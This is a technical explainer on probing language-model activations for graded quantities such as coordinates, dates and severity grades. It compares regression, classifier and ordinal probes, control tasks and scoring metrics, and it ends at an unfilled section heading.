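# Probing neural networks for graded quantities

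## What does it mean to read a graded quantity from a neural network?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds as it processes an input. A researcher records the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and then trains a much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone. Most probes have dealt with properties that an input either has or lacks, such as a sentence being in French or a picture containing a lion. Graded quantities, such as a city's latitude, the year a person died, or how much an injury hurts, vary along a scale. Reading one from a network raises problems that mostly don't arise with yes-or-no properties.

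### Inside a transformer

Researchers today mostly probe large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Few names fit into a single token. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that the open model Pythia splits 97% of the names in a large collection of places and historical figures, with a median of three tokens per name.

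The network first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. In Meta's Llama-2 family the list has 4,096 entries in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on the vectors at the current position and at earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on the current position alone. Neither part overwrites anything. Both add their output to what is already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

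$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. This running sum is the residual stream, and it is where most of the probes discussed here take their readings. After the last layer, a rescaling step and one fixed matrix turn the sum into scores for the next token.

Every layer reads from the same stream and adds to it, so *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction in the stream as traceable across layers. Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so the last token of a name is the first position where the network can have combined the whole name.

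### The probing recipe

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used a probing method and dataset that several later studies reuse. They collected the names of 39,585 places with their latitudes and longitudes, ran each name through Llama-2, and saved the residual stream at the name's last token for every layer. Each layer gives a table with one row per place and one column per activation. On some of the rows, they fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude, each as its own weighted sum of the activations. Fitting changed only the probe's weights, not the language model's. They then tested the probe on places left out of the fitting. In the largest Llama-2, the predictions reached an R² of 0.91, meaning that they accounted for 91% of the variance in the coordinates. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always guessed the average would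 score 0.

The result depends on choices made at every step, including which layer and token to probe and which labels to use. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so a probe on an early layer would have scored much lower. For news headlines, their probes predicted the publication date clearly better from a full stop added after the headline than from the headline's own last token. The choice of labels can also determine whether a linear probe succeeds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but they reached 99% when the same pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours".

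A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training items. Scoring it on unseen items only partly guards against this, because unseen sentences still contain familiar words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) therefore pairs each real task with a control task. For categories, the control task gives every word a random label and trains the probe to predict it. The probe can succeed at this task only by remembering words, so the paper subtracts the control score from the real one.

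Regressions of this kind are older than the name "probe". According to Barenholtz, researchers had recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrence by 2009. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) predicted hundreds of facts about countries from static word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that summarise which words appear near each word. Their best numeric result was for latitude and longitude, where the typical prediction missed a country's place in the ranking by 7% of the list, compared with 30% for guessing the average. Predictions were worse than guessing for numeric ISO country codes, which are assigned roughly alphabetically and don't affect how people write about a country. A year later, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers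 to every layer of image-recognition networks and gave the tool its name. They compared probes to thermometers, although their probes returned categories rather than quantities. Researchers then probed language models for syntax, sentiment, truth and much else, again mostly with categories as targets. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), built for Google's model, reduce a whole input to one score, which is used to classify it.

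### Kinds of target

What a probe can be expected to recover depends on the type of its labels. Part of speech is a category, so nouns and verbs differ but have no order. Language proficiency is an ordered grade. On the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 to C2, B2 is above B1, but we can't tell whether the step from B1 to B2 equals the step from A1 to A2. A year of death is an amount on a scale where differences have a size, so 1850 is halfway between 1800 and 1900. A day of the week is a position on a circle. Sunday is next to Monday, but numbering the days from one to seven starting on Monday puts them at opposite ends, and starting on another day separates a different pair of neighbours. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular features for weekdays and months in language models, and according to a summary from the research institute IAIFI, the models use these circles to do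 calendar arithmetic.

Researchers' choice of probe reflects an assumption about the kind of quantity they are reading. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) predicts the CEFR level of learners' essays with several probes. Linear regression fits a single line through activation space along which proficiency increases, and treats the levels as evenly spaced numbers. Ordinal regression also fits a line but uses only the order of the levels. Logistic regression ignores the order and treats the six levels, A1 to C2, as separate labels.

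### "Is it hot?" and "how hot is it?"

Suppose a probe for "hot" returns 0.99 for a sentence about a boiling kettle and 0.99 for one about a blast furnace. Both readings are right, because the probe outputs the probability that something is hot, and both things surely are. The readings don't reflect the temperature difference of well over a thousand degrees because the labels used to train the probe recorded only whether something was hot.

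A number read from a neural network can represent the probability that something is true or the amount of some quantity. Gupta and colleagues used one model for both yes-or-no facts and numeric attributes, which they scaled to between 0 and 1. They read an output of 0.8 for World Bank membership as an 80% probability, but the same output for population as an amount four fifths of the way up the scale. Feature activations inside the network are similarly ambiguous. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against always treating the size of a feature's activation as the amount of the property. For properties without degrees, and for particular things such as the Matterhorn, a larger activation is better understood as stronger evidence, or as greater salience for predicting the next token.

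Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define the distinction formally in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. An activation $h(x)$ contains a presence-coding feature if a linear classifier can recover some binary variable from it, such as whether the token is the word "cat". It contains a value-coding feature if there are weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w^\top h(x) + b$ approximates some real-valued variable $v(x)$, such as an angle or a coordinate. Presence coding requires only that a flat boundary separate the classes, while value coding requires the activations to be arranged so that equal steps in the quantity give roughly equal steps along $w$.

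A regression probe can score well even when the network represents only a handful of categories. Suppose a set of sentences mentions temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 40 degrees, and the network represents only whether the temperature is above 20. A regression probe on that one binary feature will predict 10 degrees for every cold sentence and 30 for every warm one. The variance that remains within each half is a quarter of the total, so the probe scores an R² of 0.75, even though it can't distinguish 21 degrees from 39. With four bands instead of two, the score rises to about 0.94.

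### Features as directions

The usual picture of how information sits in activations is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version that most later work starts from. Each feature $i$ of the input has its own direction $W_i$ in activation space, and if several features are active with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum

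$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Reading a feature means projecting the activation onto a suitable direction. Lee and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper on the idea that people encode numbers, a graded quantity, along an imaginary line.

Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. It can fit more if their directions are only nearly at right angles, but this causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. A well-chosen probe can remove some of this interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". A probe for "cat" that points at right angles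 to the "happy" direction still recovers "cat" perfectly, though it doesn't point along the "cat" direction. So the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the one along which the network writes it. When there are more features than dimensions and every combination of strengths is possible, no set of linear probes can read all the features perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues used small networks trained on artificial data to show how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Each feature was zero with some high probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so features varied in strength. The networks could store the extra features because most features were zero at any given time. Such features are seldom active together, and when one is off, a threshold can erase the faint signal that leaks in from others. When features were always active, the networks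 stored only as many as they had dimensions and dropped the rest.

This partly explains why the theory developed around properties that are present or absent, a focus that *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) also notes in the early work. Amounts fit the scheme less well. A threshold removes a leak of 0.1 into a feature that is off, but a leak of 0.1 into a feature at 0.6 produces 0.7, which no threshold can correct. That error is harmless if we only need to know whether the feature is present, but it makes the reading of a temperature or a date wrong. Also, a strength of zero in the sum above means that the feature is absent, but zero degrees is a temperature, and a sentence that mentions it differs from a sentence about no temperature. One coefficient on one direction can't express both whether there is a temperature and what it is.

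Like the theory, the early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis almost always concerned binary or categorical features, as Gurnee and Tegmark noted in their study of space and time. Chris Olah, who helped write the 2022 definition, said in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated two claims: that each feature occupies a single dimension, and that features are mathematically linear, meaning they combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. Olah considers the second claim the important one, and it allows features with several dimensions. Modell builds on this by letting each concept contribute a vector $\phi(z)$ that depends on its value $z$, to which the contributions of everything else in the input are added. As $z$ varies, $\phi(z)$ may trace a straight line or a curve.

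### Decodable, represented, used

A probe that predicts well shows only that the quantity can be decoded from the activations. Alain and Bengio pointed out that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, so everything a network extracts from a picture is already in the pixels. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the output. A linear probe measures how accessible the information is to a linear function. Accessibility can improve even without training. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network, random early layers cut probe error from 8% to 2%. In language models, much of the accessibility may come from the words themselves. Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's places from averaged static word embeddings, without a language model, and reached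 an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.91 for Llama-2.

A stronger claim is that the network represents the quantity as a quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the best objection to their own map. Suppose the network has only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe can give each feature a weight equal to that country's average latitude, and will then put every town at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned the geography from the labels, while the network would represent only which country each town is in. This is the same problem as in the temperature example, with countries in place of bands. Prieto and colleagues' definition of a value-coding feature doesn't exclude this case, since a weighted sum of memberships is also a linear readout with low error. The stronger claim needs evidence of order within the groups, or of sensible predictions for groups left out of the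 probe's training data.

The third claim is that the network uses the quantity to produce its output. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation has formed, which probes can test, from whether the network uses it, which requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes to match. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding includes use in the definition of representation. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if they can misrepresent the property. Harding assumes a finite set of labels, so an activation is either right or wrong about, say, whether a word is a noun. Errors about a graded quantity also vary in size, and a network may place Denver fifty kilometres from its true position or five thousand.

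Prieto and colleagues built a small network in which one can check both whether a quantity can be decoded and whether the network uses it. The network learned to tell which direction one US city lies from another, among the country's thousand most populous cities. The task is easy if one can subtract the cities' coordinates. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of cities held out from the probes' training with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the directions that carry the coordinates and removed the rest, over 90% of the dimensions, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only the coordinate directions, it fell to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give.

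## Should the probe be a regression or a classifier?

Regression is the natural first choice when labels are graded, because it uses their order and spacing. But many datasets have only yes-or-no labels, and classifiers often predict graded labels about as well as regression does. The choice affects the kinds of mistakes a probe makes more than its average score.

### Fitting a line

Write $h$ for an activation vector and $y$ for its label. Ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark used for their maps, picks the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

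$$\sum_n \left(y_n - w^\top h_n - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is the squared error over the training items, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leaving out one training item at a time and keeping the value that gave the best predictions for the items left out.

Ridge regression assumes that equal steps in the quantity correspond to equal steps along $w$. As *Stop Regressing* (2024) explains, using squared error also amounts to assuming that labels are normally distributed around the prediction with the same variance everywhere. One miss of 100 years therefore adds as much to the loss as a hundred misses of 10 years.

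To check for linearity, researchers usually fit a small nonlinear network to the same activations, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the quantity lies along a curve, this network should predict it better than a linear probe does. Gurnee and Tegmark used a network with 256 hidden units. On the largest Llama-2, it raised R² for world places only from 0.911 to 0.926, and on the smallest it lowered R² for headline dates from 0.564 to 0.467, probably by overfitting. The lack of a large gain doesn't prove that the encoding is linear, since a general-purpose network may fail to find a complicated shape from limited data. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) found no clear advantage for a nonlinear probe on numbers. But in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*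 (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025), a probe built from sine waves read integers from input embeddings more accurately than a linear one.

### Training on a threshold

Suppose the labels record only whether $y$ reaches some cut-off $c$. Logistic regression then models

$$P(y \ge c \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The quantity inside the sigmoid, $w^\top h + b$, is the log-odds. It can take any value, while the probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

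If a network encodes a severity score $z$ from 1 to 5 along one direction, a classifier trained to detect scores of 3 or more could learn $p = \sigma(4(z - 2.5))$.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Probability | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.99995 |

The probabilities for grades 4 and 5 differ by only 0.002, and both round to 1.00 at two decimals. The log-odds still rise by 4 per grade, so skipping the sigmoid recovers the grading. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this. It trains logistic regression on examples with and without a behaviour, then uses the projection onto the weight vector as a real-valued score.

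This works in the example because the network has only one direction the classifier can use. The training loss for a positive example is $-\log p$, which is 0.13 at grade 3, 0.0025 at grade 4 and 0.00005 at grade 5. Separating grades 4 and 5 would barely reduce the loss, so if another direction separates grades 2 and 3 more easily, the classifier will use it.

Suppose the network also has a yes-or-no feature for "serious", which switches on at grade 3 and is ten times as large as one step of severity. The smallest weights that put grade 2 at −2 and grade 3 at 2 now give log-odds of −2.04, −2, 2, 2.04 and 2.08 for grades 1 to 5. Nearly all the weight is on the yes-or-no feature, so the grades above the threshold are only 0.04 apart, and a little noise would hide the difference. Ridge regression on the full grades, with a small penalty, would still recover the severity from the same activations.

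The log-odds also rise with the strength of the evidence, not just with the quantity being probed, so a plain report of a moderate injury can score higher than a vague hint at a fatal one. Their scale can also be arbitrary. If a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression keep growing for as long as training continues, so a log-odds of 10 from one probe isn't comparable to a 10 from another.

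A simpler probe skips the optimisation. It takes the mean activation $\mu^+$ of the positive examples and the mean $\mu^-$ of the negative ones, and scores a new input by projecting it onto the difference:

$$\text{score}(h) = (\mu^+ - \mu^-)^\top h$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proposed using the difference of class means, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, to tell true statements from false ones, because logistic regression can tilt its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from an overlapping feature. The difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression, and its direction had more causal influence on the model's output. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the logistic weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, as *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) notes, so the two probes' directions coincide when the classes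 have equal variance in every direction.

Difference of means isn't much better for grading in the example with the "serious" feature, even though it gives a grade 5 example as much weight as a grade 3 one. With equal numbers of examples at each grade, the score rises by 102.5 between grades 2 and 3 and by 2.5 between any other neighbouring grades.

### Bins and ordered grades

A classifier can also cover the whole scale. Divide the range into $m$ bins with centres $c_1, \dots, c_m$, give every bin its own weights, and turn the bin scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. The reading is the expected value:

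$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\, c_i, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

This probe doesn't need the bins to lie along a line, or even in order. But it has $m$ times as many weights as a regression probe, and its training loss penalises probability on a neighbouring bin as much as probability at the far end of the scale. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, make the loss depend on distance by spreading each label over the bins, with a weight proportional to $e^{-|j-i|}$ for bin $j$ when the true value is in bin $i$. They also add a small squared-error term on the expected value. *Start Classifying* (2026), which is about predicting rewards in reinforcement learning, describes a version that spreads the label as a bell curve around the true value.

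Bins can also show when a probe's prediction is split between distant values. "Cambridge" may be in England or in Massachusetts. A regression probe trained with squared error is pushed toward the average of the two locations, which is in the Atlantic. A binned probe can put half its probability on each location, though its expected value is also in the Atlantic. A regression can express uncertainty by predicting quantiles. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) does this for the numbers that a language model is about to write, using a loss that penalizes over- and underestimates differently. For the 95th percentile, the loss penalizes an underestimate 19 times as much as an overestimate of the same size.

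Ordinal regression sits between a line and a set of bins. It computes one score $s(h)$, which for a linear probe is $w^\top h$, and compares it with a rising series of learned thresholds:

$$P(y > k \mid h) = \sigma(s(h) - \theta_k), \qquad \theta_1 < \theta_2 < \dots < \theta_{K-1}$$

The thresholds can be any distance apart, so the model requires no assumption about the distance between grades, as *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) points out. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026), which rates sentences from 1 to 10, converts the probabilities into a single number with $\hat{y} = 1 + \sum_k P(y > k)$.

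In the severity example, an ordinal probe that keeps the slope of 4 and has thresholds midway between neighbouring grades gives readings of 4.00 for grade 4 and 4.88 for grade 5. The probe also can't rely on the yes-or-no feature for "serious" alone, because that feature is identical for grades 4 and 5 and one of the thresholds separates them. An ordinal probe is therefore the obvious fix for a threshold classifier when someone can supply the grades. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses an ordinal output for five levels of safety risk. Because the boundaries between neighbouring levels are blurry, it softens the labels to keep the model from being overconfident.

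### Comparisons on the same data

The fullest comparison comes from *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, which fits five kinds of probe to the same activations from seven embedding models and predicts the grade of learners' essays. It merges the top two CEFR levels, leaving five grades. The averages over the seven models, with each probe at its best layer, are:

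| Probe | Weighted kappa, familiar corpora | F1, familiar corpora | Weighted kappa, held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Nonlinear regression | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Nonlinear classifier | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Essay, sentence and word length only | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

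Weighted kappa measures agreement with the true grade, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, and weights errors by their squared distance from that grade. F1 counts only exact matches. The three linear probes tie on kappa, but the classifiers lead on F1, as expected, because they are trained to predict the exact grade, while a regression is trained to minimize distance from it. When the researchers tested the probes on an unseen corpus, all five designs lost about a third of their kappa, and each came first on at least one model, so changing the design did not fix the drop.

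Results are similarly mixed for predicting the length of a model's reply, which helps servers waste less computation by batching replies of similar length. *Efficient Interactive LLM Serving with Proxy Model-based Sequence Length Prediction* (2024) trained a separate small model rather than a probe. Regression on absolute error did best, ahead of regression on squared error, ordinal classification and ordinary classification, though the best choice may depend on the dataset or model, according to the paper. Xie and colleagues later tested the regression and multi-class versions of that predictor on a new benchmark. Regression had the lower average error for three of the four larger models they tested, including Qwen2.5 3B (264 tokens against 583), and the classifier had the lower error for Llama-3.2 3B (204 against 266).

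Xie and colleagues' own predictor, which uses spread-out labels, beat both. On Qwen2.5 7B its average error was 103 tokens, compared with 138 for the method in *Don't Stop Me Now* (2024), a classifier on the model's activations with ten equal bins. But most of that lead came from the predictor's input, an average of the activations across the prompt's tokens, weighted by the model's uncertainty at each one. When the predictor used only the last token's activation, its error rose to 127.

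In one clear case, plain regression fails and a classifier succeeds. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and tried to read the first digit of its answer from the residual stream at the equals sign. Linear regression, rounded to the nearest digit, did poorly at every layer. A ten-way logistic classifier, a nonlinear classifier and a probe that reads an angle all reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. The digits formed a rough circle, and no straight line puts the points of a circle in order from 0 to 9. The logistic classifier doesn't need that order because it has separate weights for each digit.

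A classifier can also appear to beat a regression because the two probes predict different things. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger, with one in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. Regression probes predicted the size of each number from its own last token. Comparing the two predictions worked for distant numbers but fell to chance when they were within about 15% of each other. A logistic probe at the end of the question did much better on four of the seven models. A regression probe that predicted the ratio of the numbers from that same final position also beat comparing the separate predictions on every model. On the other three models, it performed about as well as the classifier. Part of the classifier's advantage therefore came from predicting the comparison directly, at a point where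 the network had already seen both numbers.

A classifier probe can recover the order of its labels even if its training ignores that order. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained softmax probes on image-and-text models to predict ordered labels, such as age groups for photographs of faces, and the probes' readings reached Spearman correlations of 0.76 to 0.94 with the true order. For scans graded for diabetic eye disease, stating the scale and answer format in the prompt raised the correlation from at most 0.37 to about 0.76.

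On this evidence, a sensible default is to use ridge regression for amounts and ordinal regression for grades, and to train a binned classifier for comparison. If the classifier does much better than the regression, the network probably doesn't represent the quantity along a straight line.

### Raw or logarithmic targets

A regression on raw values mostly fits the large ones. Misreading 1,000,000 by 1% adds 100 million to the squared error, while reading 10 as 20 adds 100. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences, so a 1% miss adds the same error at any size. It also changes the hypothesis being tested, from "the network encodes the amount along a line" to "the network encodes the logarithm of the amount along a line". Logarithms make no sense for dates and latitudes, since years have no natural zero and latitudes can be negative.

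Zhu and colleagues fitted ridge regression to the base-2 logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits. Their probes had a very high R², yet on every layer fewer than half of the readings were within 1% of the true number. This can happen because the logarithms of numbers spread over that range have a standard deviation of about 8.6. A probe with an R² of 0.999 can therefore distinguish thousands from millions almost perfectly and still have a typical error of 0.27 on the log scale, which is a factor of 1.2 in the number itself.

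Piskorz and colleagues found that neither squared error nor a log transform worked well for training on targets that ranged from thousandths to tens of thousands. Their nonlinear probe uses a classifier to predict the power of ten and a regression to predict the number divided by that power, then averages over the three most likely powers to get its final prediction. The classifier picked the right power over 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, where the range of sizes is no longer a problem, the probe predicted the number the model would write with a mean squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.065 for the best simple baseline, the average of the series in the prompt.

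### More weights than examples

The larger embedding models in the essay study produce vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the training set had about 4,800 essays. A linear probe on these vectors has nearly one weight per essay. The nonlinear probes, whose hidden layer was as wide as the input, had almost 17 million weights in total. A linear regression with more weights than training items can generally fit any set of labels exactly, including random ones.

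Ridge regression penalizes large weights. Along a principal direction of the activations with total squared variation $s^2$, the penalty multiplies the ordinary regression weight by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Directions in which the activations vary a lot therefore keep most of their weight, while those in which they vary little lose nearly all of it. The penalty also shrinks predictions towards the mean, which is a problem for a severity probe because extreme cases look milder than they are.

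Another remedy is to reduce the activations to their top few principal components before fitting the probe. When Gurnee and Tegmark did this, the probe could recover the rank order of places and dates from a few components, but it needed many more to reach a high R². They concluded that the model represents space and time, and that the probe uses most of its weights to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years.

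### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-label test for memorisation and used "selectivity" to mean the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, while a nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The nonlinear probe was about as good at the real task but memorised many more of the random labels. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy on random labels to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on real ones, which was 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular safeguard, didn't reliably help.

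The gap depends on both the probe and how easily each word can be identified from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from an untrained network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it assigns one fixed label to each word, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb.

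Hewitt and Liang's control needs to be changed for most graded quantities. It works because the same words recur in the test set, so a probe can reuse the labels it memorised. In a list of places, each name appears only once. If we shuffle the latitudes across the whole list, no probe can predict the held-out ones, and the control shows little except that no test data leaked into training. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check in *How Much is Left?* on a linear probe for the number of tokens left in a model's answer. The probe's average error was 34.5 tokens with the real labels and about 67 with shuffled labels, close to the 70 from always guessing the median.

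In a more informative control, they predicted an answer's total length from the question's length and words, without using the model. This improved on guessing the median by half as much as a probe on the end of the question did. Shuffling the labels can't reveal such a shortcut, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the question's length and words.

Shuffling labels within groups can test whether a probe relies only on group membership. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different positions in a model's reasoning for whether they lead to success. A probe could score well by detecting the position and predicting its usual success rate, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 on one model and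 0.26 on another. The same method could test whether a latitude probe detects only which country a place is in. The control probe would be retrained with latitudes shuffled within each country, and if its score barely fell, the original probe was relying mainly on the country.

### Held-out items and held-out ranges

If towns are split randomly into training and test sets, a probe can place the test towns by recognising their country, so Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole countries. On the largest Llama-2, this raised their error measure (0.5 for random guessing) from 0.071 to 0.164. For historical figures, holding out whole centuries raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

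Regression and classification perform very differently on this test. A regression probe that has never seen a temperature between 20 and 30 degrees can still predict 25. A classifier has no training examples for the bins in that range, so it learns not to choose them. Kadlčík and colleagues faced an extreme case. A model has only one input embedding for each number, so every number in their test set is a class that the probe has never seen, and an ordinary classifier is useless. They used regression, as well as classifiers whose output weights they built from a code for each integer, such as its binary digits, so that what the probe learned about some numbers carried over to others.

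Testing a probe on a different kind of text is a harder test than leaving a gap in the range. Merzouk and colleagues trained length probes on one dataset and tested them on another. A probe succeeded if it beat the best constant guess for the new data. Probes trained on natural language succeeded in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on synthetic counting exercises succeeded in 2 of 28, both times on another counting exercise. One of these synthetic-data probes had been off by only 4 tokens on average on its own counting task.

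### Scoring a graded probe

R² compares the squared error with the variance of the labels:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar{y})^2}$$

R² depends on how spread out the test items are. If a probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is 30 years and the dates have a standard deviation of 300 years, R² is $1 - 900/90{,}000 = 0.99$. If the error is the same but the dates are spread evenly over a single century, their standard deviation is about 29 years and their variance about 833, so R² is $1 - 900/833 = -0.08$, which is worse than guessing the average date. A high R² for dates across three thousand years therefore doesn't show that the probe can order two people who died in the same century.

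Spearman correlation uses only rank order, so it ignores any distortion that keeps the order. In the severity example, the probabilities and the log-odds both have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the true grade, though the probabilities squeeze the top grades together. R² does reflect this squeezing, and the best straight-line fit from probability to grade has an R² of only 0.84. Spearman correlation is the better choice when the labels have no reliable spacing, or when the probe's output only has to rank cases for review.

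AUROC requires a cut-off grade and measures only whether cases at or above it score higher than cases below it. Suppose a probe gives grades 1 to 5 the scores −6, −2, 10, 6 and 2. Its AUROC for "3 or more" is a perfect 1, although it ranks the top three grades in reverse order and its Spearman correlation is only 0.6. AUROC is therefore a reasonable score for a probe that only has to flag cases at or above the cut-off, but a poor one for a probe that has to measure the grade itself. None of these rank-based scores tests calibration, which is whether predictions given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

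Mean absolute error is the easiest score to act on because it is in the units of the quantity, but it needs something to compare it with. Merzouk and colleagues' probe for tokens remaining was off by an average of 37 tokens on Llama-3.1's answers to school arithmetic problems and 110 on its answers to competition mathematics. Part of that difference comes from the data, since competition answers vary more in length. The errors were 52% and 73% of the error from always guessing the median. It also helps to estimate the lowest error a probe could achieve. Across ten sampled answers to each arithmetic question, an answer's length differed from the median of the others by about 35 tokens on average. No probe given only the question could do much better than that, so the 42-token error of their question-only probe was close to the limit.

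## Do language models hold places and dates as coordinates?

A linear probe on the smallest Llama-2 predicts the coordinates of places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset with median errors of about 3 degrees for latitude and 8 for longitude. The model may arrange places by location, or it may represent only which country each place is in, with the probe learning where the countries are. The evidence puts Llama-2 somewhere between the two. For dates, the evidence is consistent with an imprecise timeline, but also with labels for overlapping historical eras.

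### Six datasets

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dates, and ran every name through three sizes of Llama-2 and six of Pythia. They fitted a ridge regression at each layer. The table gives the R² at 60% of the models' depth.

| Dataset | Items | R², Llama-2 7B | R², Llama-2 70B | Error, 70B | Error with group held out, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
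| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

An item's error is the share of all predictions that land closer to its true position than its own prediction does, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5. Gurnee and Tegmark preferred this measure to distance in kilometres because a 500 km miss matters more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia.

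Larger models did better on every dataset. Pythia did much worse than Llama-2, probably because it trained on 300 billion tokens rather than 2 trillion. Scores were lowest on the New York dataset, as expected, because few texts mention the schools, churches and housing projects it lists.

Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them by a smaller amount. So the information seems to appear whenever the model recognises the name, whether or not the model is asked for it.

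The list of world places comes from English Wikipedia, which favours the English-speaking world. It has far more railway stations in Britain than in any other country, so a probe could learn that stations tend to be in Britain.

### Country labels or coordinates?

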